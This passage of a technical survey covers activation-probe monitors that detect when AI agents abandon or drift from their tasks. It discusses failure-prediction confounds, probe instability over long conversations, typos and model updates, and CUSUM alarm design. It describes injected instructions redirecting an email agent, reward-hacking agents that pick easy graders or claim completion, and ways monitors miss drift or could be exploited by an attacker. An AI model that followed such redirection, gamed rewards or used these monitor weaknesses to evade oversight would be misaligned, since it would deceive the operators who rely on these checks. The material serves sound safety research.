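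After one round in TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUROC of 0.86, and the one for Qwen3-1.7B had 0.81. In WebShop, the signal came later. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third, and for Llama-3.2-3B it was near chance until after the second round. A predictor that used only token probabilities, text lengths and error messages did little better than chance in the first round. In ALFWorld, with a Qwen model of the same family and size as the one in *Goal-Drift Probes*, the early signal had an AUROC of 0.815 over 477 runs. That is lower than the 0.88 to 0.91 on the fresh collections, but the readings came earlier and the set-ups differed, so the gap means little.

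An agent that has taken one action has had almost no chance to abandon its task. The early signal more likely reflects how hard the task is for that model, or a misunderstanding of the instruction from the start, in which case there is no change point to find. Work on single questions supports this. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's step-by-step reasoning would reach the right answer. Before the model had generated any tokens, the classifier already performed well, and using later reasoning steps did not always improve it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also predicts success from activations that precede the answer.

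*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem most thoroughly. In its example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at the runs can give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor scores the failure higher in 81 pairs and lower in one, and it ties on the 18 pairs where both attempts are at the same task. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it can't distinguish failures from successes within either task.

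The usual AUROC hides this because it pools all the runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split it as

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(cross),

where A(within) compares runs of the same task by the same model, A(cross) compares all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that are of the first kind. In their main collections w was at most 0.00068. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect prediction within each task, and nothing else changed, its pooled score would rise by only about 0.0003.

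Monitors performed much worse when researchers scored them within tasks. On 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour had a pooled AUROC of 0.64 after two turns and 0.75 after 20, but only 0.52 and 0.65 within tasks. On a second collection of 67,074 runs, it stayed at chance within tasks for the first 20 turns. The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations of two open models that had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. Early in the runs, these probes also discriminated only weakly within tasks. For one of the models, the data were only sufficient to reliably detect an AUROC above about 0.55, so a small signal may exist.

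Neither *Doomed from the Start* nor the abstract of *Goal-Drift Probes* reports a within-task score. Ruan and colleagues never tested a probe on a task it had trained on. This prevents memorisation, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. They ran every TextCraft task eight times and every WebShop task four times, so they could compare runs of the same task using the data they already have. Probes may do better on this comparison than they did for the coding agents, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found stronger signals in weaker agents and later in a run, and the probes in *Goal-Drift Probes* read a weak agent's activations shortly before it fails.

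### Labelling each step

The final outcome is a crude label for a long run. If an agent works well for 20 steps and then makes a fatal mistake, training on the outcome marks the 20 good steps as failing too. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, label each step separately. They let the agent continue from each step several times and average the final rewards to estimate how likely it is to succeed from there.

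The researchers then use conformal prediction, which labels a step by comparing it with known examples and limits the error rate. Suppose eight of ten continuations from a step succeed, giving it a reward of 0.8, and there are 99 successful and 99 failing steps for comparison. If 59 of the successful steps have a reward of 0.8 or lower, the step's success score is (59 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.60. If four of the failing steps have a reward of 0.8 or higher, its failure score is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The step is labeled "success" because its success score is at least 0.1 and its failure score is below 0.1. A step that scores at least 0.1 on both gets no label. If new steps resemble the comparison steps, the method mislabels at most 10% of each kind.

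Kaur and colleagues trained a linear probe on these labels for each layer and step of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent. In ALFWorld, accuracy was 95% at step 2 and 75% at step 10, and fell as low as 60% in between. All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of five, as they would be with about 20 test examples per step, so differences between layers are mostly noise. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar tasks and 50% to 100% on new ones. A second set of scores matches these results only if familiar and new tasks are swapped, so one pair of tables is probably mislabelled.

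Leaving out ambiguous steps also makes the test easier than live monitoring, which has to score every step. When the researchers pushed the agent's activations towards success at step 3, accuracy in ScienceWorld rose by 1.1%, a much weaker effect than inserting a task vector has.

Another labelling scheme marks the first serious error that the agent does not correct. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses this scheme to train a monitor on a web agent's visible behaviour rather than its activations. The scheme suits sequential detection better than a single outcome label because it divides each failed run into a sound part and a failing part at a known step. But the error may be a wrong click made while the agent is still pursuing its assigned task, so the marked step does not necessarily show when the agent abandoned that task.

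### From "about to fail" to "has left the task"

Kaur and colleagues describe an agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searched the shelves, then tried to use a nonexistent drawer, believing the paper was inside. They call this drift, but the agent was still looking for the paper, so under the definition a drift monitor needs, it was failing at its task rather than abandoning it.

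Such failures are probably common in ALFWorld. Chen and Chen tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as in *Goal-Drift Probes* but with a different prompt, on 134 unseen games. It solved 18.7% with the unmodified instruction, 36.6% when the instruction also gave the object's correct location, and 3.0% when it gave a false one. An agent that had abandoned the task would gain little from learning where the object was, so many of the failures must come from not finding it. If an operator treated predicted failure as abandonment, even a perfect failure predictor would raise an alarm on about 81% of the games with the unmodified instruction.

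Activations can clearly signal an error that an agent makes while still pursuing its task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) trained probes to predict when a web agent would select a page element that does not exist. Steering the model with a probe's weights cut these errors by up to 85%, but also turned 7% of valid selections into errors. The probes did much worse when the text format of the action list changed, so a probe's reading might not keep the same meaning throughout a run.

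In a grid world, researchers can check what an agent was trying to do when it went wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-OSS-20B a whole grid as text and asked it to find its way around walls to a goal square. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid, square by square, from the model's activations. It got about 70% of squares right, compared with 39% for a linear probe on mid-sized grids. The reconstructed maps were imprecise, but they usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

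The researchers then calculated the best move on each reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the map decoded from the agent's activations. These look like the moves of an agent that was heading for the goal but was wrong about where the walls were. Some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves, and changing the activations at a single layer did not reliably change the agent's moves. Still, if the decoding is roughly right, many of the errors that a failure probe would learn from occurred while the agent was still pursuing its task.

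Arghal and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan, which is closer to what a drift monitor needs. Their decoder predicted the next ten moves together. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. A monitor could in principle compare the decoded plan with the assigned goal, but the decoding becomes less accurate after the first few moves, and it required a more complex decoder than a linear probe.

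Agents can also take a detour and still succeed. In one version of the grid, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%, so it did both in at least 15.9% of runs. A label based on the outcome would not record these detours, though it is debatable whether a short detour counts as leaving the task.

The resignation letter is a clearer case, because the browser agent apparently sent it without difficulty. A probe that responds to confusion, repeated errors or a hard task may have nothing to detect here. It also could not have predicted the redirection three steps ahead, because the agent's activations before it opens the message are the same whether the message is harmless or malicious. Fomin, David and LeVi confirmed this in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* for a pair of scenarios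 with the same beginning, where the model's states were indistinguishable until the text first differed. Early warning is possible for failures whose causes are already in the context, but not for redirection by outside text the agent has yet to read.

Fomin and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B between detecting the context and predicting the model's behaviour. The subject area of a prompt could be decoded from the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for future behaviour reached only 0.801 and was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six cases, probes trained on one subject area did not help in another. The task probe in ALFWorld could have the same weakness, detecting the instruction almost perfectly but the agent's behaviour much less well.

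Another result in *Goal-Drift Probes* weighs against using its failure signal to detect abandonment. The directions for different types of failure had cosines of at least 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the researchers conclude that there is a single "about-to-fail" axis. A single axis would make failure easier to predict, but a probe along it would give much the same score to an agent that had lost its goal and one that could not find a bowl. The similarity may also be partly an artefact. If each direction is measured from the same successful runs to one type of failure, the shared starting point makes the directions look alike.

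By contrast, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) found at least two distinct failures within "goal drift", each with its own fix. Without the software that stored its commitments, the agent abandoned its own plan at almost every step, while the other kind of error did not appear. This evidence comes from logs of the agent's behaviour, not from activations. The agent completed none of its tasks with or without the software, so labelling runs as successes or failures could not have distinguished the two conditions.

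### An experiment that would separate them

To tell whether a probe detects failure or abandonment of the task, researchers need runs in which the two occur independently. ALFWorld could supply all four combinations. Suppose the user asks the agent to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, and some runs redirect the agent to heating the bowl instead. The table shows how an ideal failure detector and an ideal abandonment detector would behave, where failure means failing at whatever the agent is working on.

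| What the agent does | How to produce it | Failure detector | Abandonment detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the bowl | Leave the game unchanged | Silent | Silent |
| Tries to clean the bowl but cannot | Remove the bowl from the house | Alarm | Silent |
| Heats the bowl | Redirect the agent | Silent | Alarm |
| Tries to heat the bowl but cannot | Redirect the agent and remove the bowl | Alarm | Alarm |

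The second and third rows matter most. ALFWorld would record both runs as failures because no clean bowl reaches the cabinet, so a probe trained on its outcomes isn't trained to distinguish them. An existing failure probe that scores high only in the second row detects difficulty, while one that scores high only in the third could justifiably be called a drift monitor.

The labels have to come from what the agent does, since inserting a new instruction does not guarantee that the agent follows it. Chen and Chen cite earlier work in which agents kept acting on their original goal after researchers corrupted the instruction. Menon and colleagues' investment simulation is a useful model because it scores at every step which goal the agent's money serves, regardless of how the fund performs. The scoring should also allow for different ways of reaching the same result. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement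 Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift relative to the whole set of valid ways to do a task, so an agent that searches the drawers before the cabinets has not drifted.

Some runs should include the instruction to heat the bowl but have the agent ignore it and keep cleaning. Without them, a probe could succeed as TaskTracker does, by detecting that a new command is present. Every comparison should also use the same game at the same step, so that the probe can't rely on difficulty or step number. None of the probe studies reports such an experiment.

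ALFWorld also suits this test because different tasks can begin with the same actions. To clean or heat a bowl, the agent first searches cupboards and drawers, and its actions differ only once it has the bowl. Until then, the action log cannot show which task the agent is pursuing. A probe that could identify the task during the search, and that raised no alarm when the agent ignored the second instruction, would give a warning before the first wrong action.

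## Checking that a reading keeps its meaning through a long run

A probe that identifies an agent's task correctly on short examples may still be unreliable in a long run, because the probe's direction in the activations may not keep the same meaning as the context grows. Suppose a drift probe gives an agent that is summarising emails an average score of 0.2 at step 1, and the alarm threshold is 0.6. If the growing context raises the score by 0.001 per step, the average reaches about 0.7 at step 500, and the alarm sounds although the agent is still summarising. If a long context instead lowers the scores of agents that have left their task, the monitor may miss a redirection at step 400 that it would have caught at step 10.

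### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues showed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) that a direction can even reverse its meaning. They studied factuality and ethics, not task identity. For factuality, they gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes/no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activations while the model processed the answer and trained a linear probe on them to separate factual answers from false ones.

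The margin score is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all questions. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, it contributes −2.5. A margin near zero means the probe no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones overall, and a negative margin means it scores the wrong answers higher overall.

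Researchers trained a factuality probe on questions with no preceding conversation. Its readings reversed after three exchanges in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers, and so did an ethics probe's. These probes might have tracked which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new factuality probe had to work with and without the game.

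The probe still reversed in other conversations. The researchers replayed two prewritten dialogues, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the probe's margin became negative in both conversations. On generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, it stayed roughly the same. An operator who tested this probe only on generic questions would have concluded that it was stable.

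The model's answers changed along with the probe's readings. The model's accuracy on generic questions fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions. So the probe still tracked something about the model's behaviour, but "factuality" was the wrong name for it. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the margin moved back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had a much weaker effect.

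In one test, the researchers added to the chakra conversation an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin on generic questions fell, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A monitor that relied on the margin would have registered a change that did not appear in the model's answers.

The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version, so a stability test on a small model may not apply to a larger one. Steering the activations along a related direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions with no preceding conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. In the consciousness conversation, the same kind of steering kept its usual effect. A probe or intervention that passes a test in one long context may therefore fail in another.

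### What carries over to task identity

These results justify testing a task probe late in real runs, on the material the agent is working with, but they do not show that task directions reverse. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, and the dramatic ones drew the model into unusual roles. An agent that reads emails for 500 steps may never adopt such a role, although an injected instruction that gives it a new identity might lead it to.

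Evidence on task identity is more encouraging, but it comes from short prompts. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms. After one complete example, linear classifiers could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, even from tokens such as "Q" and "A" that were the same in every task. Accuracy remained high on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, so differences in wording do not explain the result.

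The researchers also trained a classifier on some of these formatting tokens and tested it on another. In Gemma 3 27B, it identified 75% to 81% of the list-manipulation tasks, where chance was about 6%, and all of the other tasks. So the direction for task identity was largely the same across these tokens. Each prompt contained only eight examples, far less text than an agent processes in a long run.

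Activations may reveal a task without that information controlling what the model does. Task vectors do control it, but they appeared almost only at the token just before an answer. A probe that reads other tokens could therefore keep detecting the assigned task after the agent has abandoned it. When a prompt combined several tasks, such as finding an antonym and then a capital city, the task vector before the answer encoded only the first task. A probe's reading might similarly change when an agent moves from searching an inbox to writing the summary, even though both steps belong to the same job.

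More examples also made the task vectors smaller and less variable in Gemma, but often larger and more variable in some Qwen3 models. Such changes in size can alter a linear probe's score even when the task hasn't changed, and the direction of the effect could differ between models.

### Long inputs, typos and new conditions

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. The simplest, which averages a linear score over all tokens, missed 13.7% of attack requests in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones padded with computer code. Averaging dilutes the signal in long prompts. If 100 tokens score 5 each and the rest score zero, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.0006 in one of 900,000.

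Using the highest score in the prompt avoids dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of harmless short ones. A probe that took the highest weighted average across windows of ten tokens missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A drift monitor can avoid some of this problem by reading a fixed number of tokens at each step instead of pooling the whole history, though the activations at those tokens will still depend on what came before.

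Small changes in the text can matter as much as its length. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a probe that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of a user's message and classifies the message as malicious or benign. They added ordinary typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or typing a full stop instead of a question mark, which changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign messages, the share of malicious messages detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but moving the threshold could not restore the original performance.

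A typo rotates the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. For comparison, the readings for two different prompts in Llama were about 35 degrees apart. The effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a typo does the most harm when it comes just before the token that the probe reads. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the reading by 26 degrees, while a typo ten tokens earlier rotated it by less than 5.

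David and colleagues compared several ways to make the probe less sensitive. The table shows how many percentage points the detection rate fell with each one, at a false-alarm rate of 1% of benign messages.

| What the probe reads | A few slips near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
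| All tokens, using the highest scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| All tokens, equal average after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |

Reading more tokens nearly eliminates the loss from typos near the end, but an equal average over the whole message does badly when typos are everywhere. Two other fixes reduced the loss from typos near the end while keeping a single reading. Training the probe on messages with typos reduced it to 3.7 points. Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, and training and reading the probe at the end of that text, reduced it to 0.6. TaskTracker's eliciting prompt also puts fixed text between the outside text and the reading, so it may offer similar protection. This is worth testing because tool results can end in anything from a closing bracket to a truncated log entry.

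Unfamiliar data reduced detection more than typos did. David and colleagues tested the probe on datasets it had not been trained on, without adding typos, and it detected only 38.9% of malicious messages at the same false-alarm rate. The extra text raised this to 47.2%. A probe that works despite typos may therefore still fail when an agent starts using a new tool.

A probe that predicts a robot's failures can transfer poorly from one visual disturbance to another. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, step by step. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's success from 57 to 17 of 100 simulated episodes. A linear probe trained under this condition identified the steps shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972.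 When the researchers shifted the camera image instead and left the probe unchanged, the AUROC was 0.689.

The training and test episodes shared starting positions and a random seed, so the 0.972 score may partly reflect test episodes that nearly repeated training ones. A cruder probe, based on the difference between the average activations of failed and successful episodes, scored 0.654 with the rectangle and 0.635 with the shifted camera. Its score fell only slightly because it had learned little that was specific to the rectangle. The equivalent test for an agent is to train the probe on some tools or websites and test it on others.

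### When the same score calls for different responses

Interpreting even a stable score may require information about the agent's situation. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. They added actions such as "choose easy grader" and "claim task complete" to the game ALFWorld, and fine-tuned Qwen agents on harmless examples, reward-hacking examples or mixtures of the two. The agent trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score on an activation-based measure of reward hacking. But an agent trained on a mixture exploited the game most, so a higher score did not always mean worse behaviour.

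The researchers then tried to predict whether the next action would be bad in a broad sense, which included invalid and counterproductive moves. The activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next words, and context such as the step number and previous action, raised this to 0.667. For explicit exploits, the AUROC was 0.769 with the score alone and 0.756 with all the features, though there were just 184 such actions. The added features therefore helped predict bad actions in general, but had no clear benefit in these data for exploits, the behaviour the score was built to detect.

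Wilhelm and Kao argue that the state indicated by a high score leads to an exploit only if the environment offers one. In the email example, the same drift score matters more when the agent can send a message than when it can only read one. A monitor should record the available tools with each score, so that the operator can test whether the score means the same in both situations.

### After a model update

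A probe fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals on two models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile and those for refusals the least, so results for one probe are weak evidence about another on the same model.

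Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, which means the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the probes without labels, by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC.

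Other methods are meant to make probes less dependent on one version of a model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. In that paper, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples lowered the score of standard probes by 8.1 points, while probes with one shared set of references lost 0.1 to 1.2 points across updates. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between different models using unlabelled text and found that simple probes with no settings to tune transferred best.

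An alarm can stop working well even when its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes that detect harmful prompts, keeping each probe and its threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of benign prompts, while the AUROC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. After an update from one version of Mistral's chat model to the next, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% of harmful prompts, with the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.973.

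If an update adds 0.3 to every score, for example, their order and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but more benign prompts cross a fixed threshold. When benign scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ((threshold − mean) / standard deviation),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives a rate of 1%. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4%. If the standard deviation grows by a quarter instead, it becomes 3.1%.

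Shire and Kim used this calculation on stored benign prompts after an update. In their first set of updates, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on the AUROC flagged only 2% of them. The calculation also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones did not reliably restore the false-alarm rate, so a probe repaired this way still needs its threshold checked. The rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one method of fitting the map, and in 13 of them with another.

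### A stability check for a drift monitor

None of these studies followed a task probe through hundreds of steps, so operators need to test their own. They should start with runs in which a reviewer has confirmed, from the agent's actions, that it stayed on its task and within its limits. The runs should range from about 10 steps to the longest the agent will face in use. Software can then replay each run by feeding the recorded text through the model and saving the probe's score at each step, without generating anything new. Lampinen and colleagues' results support using replays, since they found similar changes when Gemma had produced the conversation itself and when they replayed one it hadn't produced.

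A probe that always returned 0.2 would look stable across on-task runs, so the operator should also redirect copies of those runs at, say, steps 10, 100 and 400, and confirm that the agent follows the new task. Subtracting the on-task score from the redirected score at the same step gives a measure like the margin. If this difference is 0.5 after an early redirection and 0.1 after a late one, the probe is getting worse at detecting drift.

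For the on-task runs, the operator plots the mean, spread and autocorrelation of the scores by step. Because easy runs end early, the overall mean can rise even when no run's score changes. For example, if 60 easy runs score 0.2 throughout and end before step 100, while 40 hard runs score 0.5 throughout and continue, the mean rises from 0.32 to 0.5. Measuring each run against its own early steps avoids this error. The operator then puts the mean and spread for each stretch of steps into the formula above to see how the false-alarm rate changes along the run.

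Autocorrelation measures how closely each score resembles the one before it, after subtracting the usual score for that step. An alarm that adds up evidence gains less from readings that repeat the same error. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional step between scores, 25 readings estimate the average only about as well as three independent ones.

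The operator should then line up the runs by event instead of by step number. One plot can show the scores just before and after each type of tool result, including results with typos, cut-off text and unfamiliar formats. Another can show the scores just before and after context summaries, using only summaries that a reviewer has confirmed kept the task and its limits. Otherwise the operator could mistake real drift for a fault in the probe. The table lists the main patterns to look for, assuming that higher scores mean drift.

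| What the plots show | Likely cause | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The on-task mean rises steadily | The score partly tracks context length | False alarms late in long runs |
| The mean is level but the spread grows | The activations become more variable | More isolated false alarms |
| Autocorrelation rises | Errors last for many steps | Long false alarms that more readings do not correct |
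| Scores jump at tool results, then recover | The probe responds to the format of new text | Short false alarms at predictable steps |
| Scores jump at a summary and stay high | The shorter context has changed the normal reading | A lasting false alarm after each summary |
| Redirected scores fall to the on-task level | The probe no longer separates the tasks | Missed drift |
| Redirected scores fall below on-task scores | The direction has reversed | Alarms on sound work and silence during drift |

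The remedy depends on how the scores change during the run. Comparing them with a moving baseline can correct for a slow rise, though it may also hide an agent's gradual drift from its task. A short jump at tool results may disappear if the probe reads a few tokens later, and recalibrating the threshold can correct for a stable change in the scores' mean or spread. When the gap between redirected and on-task scores closes or reverses, no threshold will help, and the probe needs retraining on examples from late in long runs.

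The operator should repeat the check after every change of model, including fine-tuning and quantisation, and after changes to the system prompt or the software that writes the summaries. Replaying the same stored runs makes the old and new scores comparable. For the redirected runs, the operator also needs to confirm again that the agent follows the redirecting instruction, because an updated agent may refuse one that the old agent followed.

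## Turning a stream of readings into an alarm, and how fast it can come

A probe gives only one noisy reading per step, even if the meaning of its readings stays stable, so the monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In the standard formulation, the readings follow one distribution while the agent is on task and another from the change point (step 17 in the email example) onwards.

A stopping rule decides after each reading whether to sound the alarm, using only the readings so far. The average run length is the mean number of steps before a false alarm when the agent never leaves its task. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both the average run length and the detection delay, so a fair comparison of two rules uses the same average run length for both. A rule that ignores the readings and sounds the alarm with a chance of 1 in 10,000 at every step has an average run length of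 10,000 steps, but it also takes about 10,000 steps to catch a change.

### CUSUM worked by hand

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It converts each reading x into evidence by comparing how likely that reading is after a change, p₁(x), with how likely it is on task, p₀(x). The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive when the reading is more typical of drift. CUSUM keeps a running total S that starts at zero:

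S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)])

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose on-task readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change raises the mean to 1. The log ratio for a reading x is then x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5. The table applies this formula to made-up readings from the email run, with a threshold of 3.

| Step | Reading | Evidence | Total |
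|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 14 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 15 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 17 (change) | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| 19 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 1.7 | +1.2 | 3.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at step 21, a delay of four steps. No single reading is remarkable. The highest is 1.9, and about 3% of on-task readings exceed that.

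On-task readings contribute −0.5 on average, so without the floor at zero the total would be about −8 after 16 on-task steps, and evidence of drift would first have to cancel that out. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that, with the floor, the total equals the strongest case for a change starting at any earlier step, or zero if no starting point has evidence in its favour. The step after the last zero is an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to locate the start of an attack within a prompt. In the table, the last zero is at step 16, so the estimate is step 17.

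A threshold of 3 keeps the arithmetic short but gives a false alarm about every 120 steps. Raising it to about 7.4 extends the average run length between false alarms to 10,000 steps.

### Lorden's bound

The best possible delay depends on how much the two distributions differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures this as the average of ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)] over readings after the change. It is expressed in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Suppose a probe reads only "high" or "low", and reads high on 10% of on-task steps and 50% of drifted ones. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats per step. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, D is half the square of the shift in the mean, so a shift of 1 gives 0.5 nats.

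Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that for long average run lengths no stopping rule can have a worst-case delay much below

ln(average run length) / D.

The logarithm comes from how rarely sound work produces misleading evidence. Readings that favour a change by a factor of 100 occur on sound runs about a hundredth as often as on drifted ones. A rule that accepts such evidence will therefore raise a false alarm about once in every 100 opportunities, and a rule that must run for 10,000 steps without one needs a factor of about 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the monitor must collect about 9.2 nats of evidence. Each drifted reading supplies D nats on average, so detection takes about 9.2/D steps.

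CUSUM reaches this limit when it uses the true distributions, because a threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h and the delay is at most about h/D (*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, 2026). George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's worst-case measure.

For normal readings, formulas that treat time as continuous give more precise values:

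average run length = (e^h − h − 1) / D

delay = (h + e^(−h) − 1) / D

With a shift of 1 and an average run length of 10,000, the first formula gives h = 8.52 and the second gives a delay of about 15 steps. A real monitor works in steps, so its total usually jumps past the threshold. It can therefore use the lower threshold of 7.4, with almost the same delay.

The table compares CUSUM with a rule that raises an alarm when a single reading exceeds 3.72, a threshold that on-task readings exceed once in 10,000 steps. The AUROC column shows how well a single reading separates drifted steps from on-task ones.

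| Shift in the mean | AUROC of one reading | D (nats) | ln(10,000) / D | CUSUM delay | Delay with a single-reading threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 | about 1,550 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | about 300 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

In the first three rows, CUSUM's delay is shorter than the minimum from Lorden's formula. The formula keeps only the term that dominates when the average run length is very large, and it omits a constant that still matters at 10,000 steps. It is therefore better treated as a rough estimate of the delay than as a strict lower bound.

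With CUSUM, a probe with an AUROC of 0.76 catches a change in about 15 steps, 20 times faster than a threshold on single readings, even though that AUROC would look weak in most of the studies described so far. When the shift is 3, CUSUM is only twice as fast, because one or two readings are then nearly enough to detect the change. Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. For a shift of 1, raising the average run length from 10,000 to 100,000 steps adds fewer than five steps, while halving the shift more than triples the delay.

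A delay of fifteen steps may still be too long, because the email agent abandons its task at step 17 and sends the documents at step 19, while the alarm would come at about step 31. A monitor that reads the activations before each action runs gets three readings, at steps 17, 18 and 19, in time to stop the documents from being sent. To raise the alarm within three readings on average, it needs a shift of about 2.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 for a single reading.

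CUSUM also requires choosing a shift size in advance. If the monitor is set up for a shift of 1 and the actual shift is 0.5, the evidence averages zero after the change, and the delay is about 73 steps, compared with about 49 for a rule designed for a shift of 0.5. If the actual shift is 0.25, the delay is about 520 steps, compared with about 150 for a rule designed for that shift. An attacker who can choose the size of the shift can exploit this.

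### When the score comes from a trained probe

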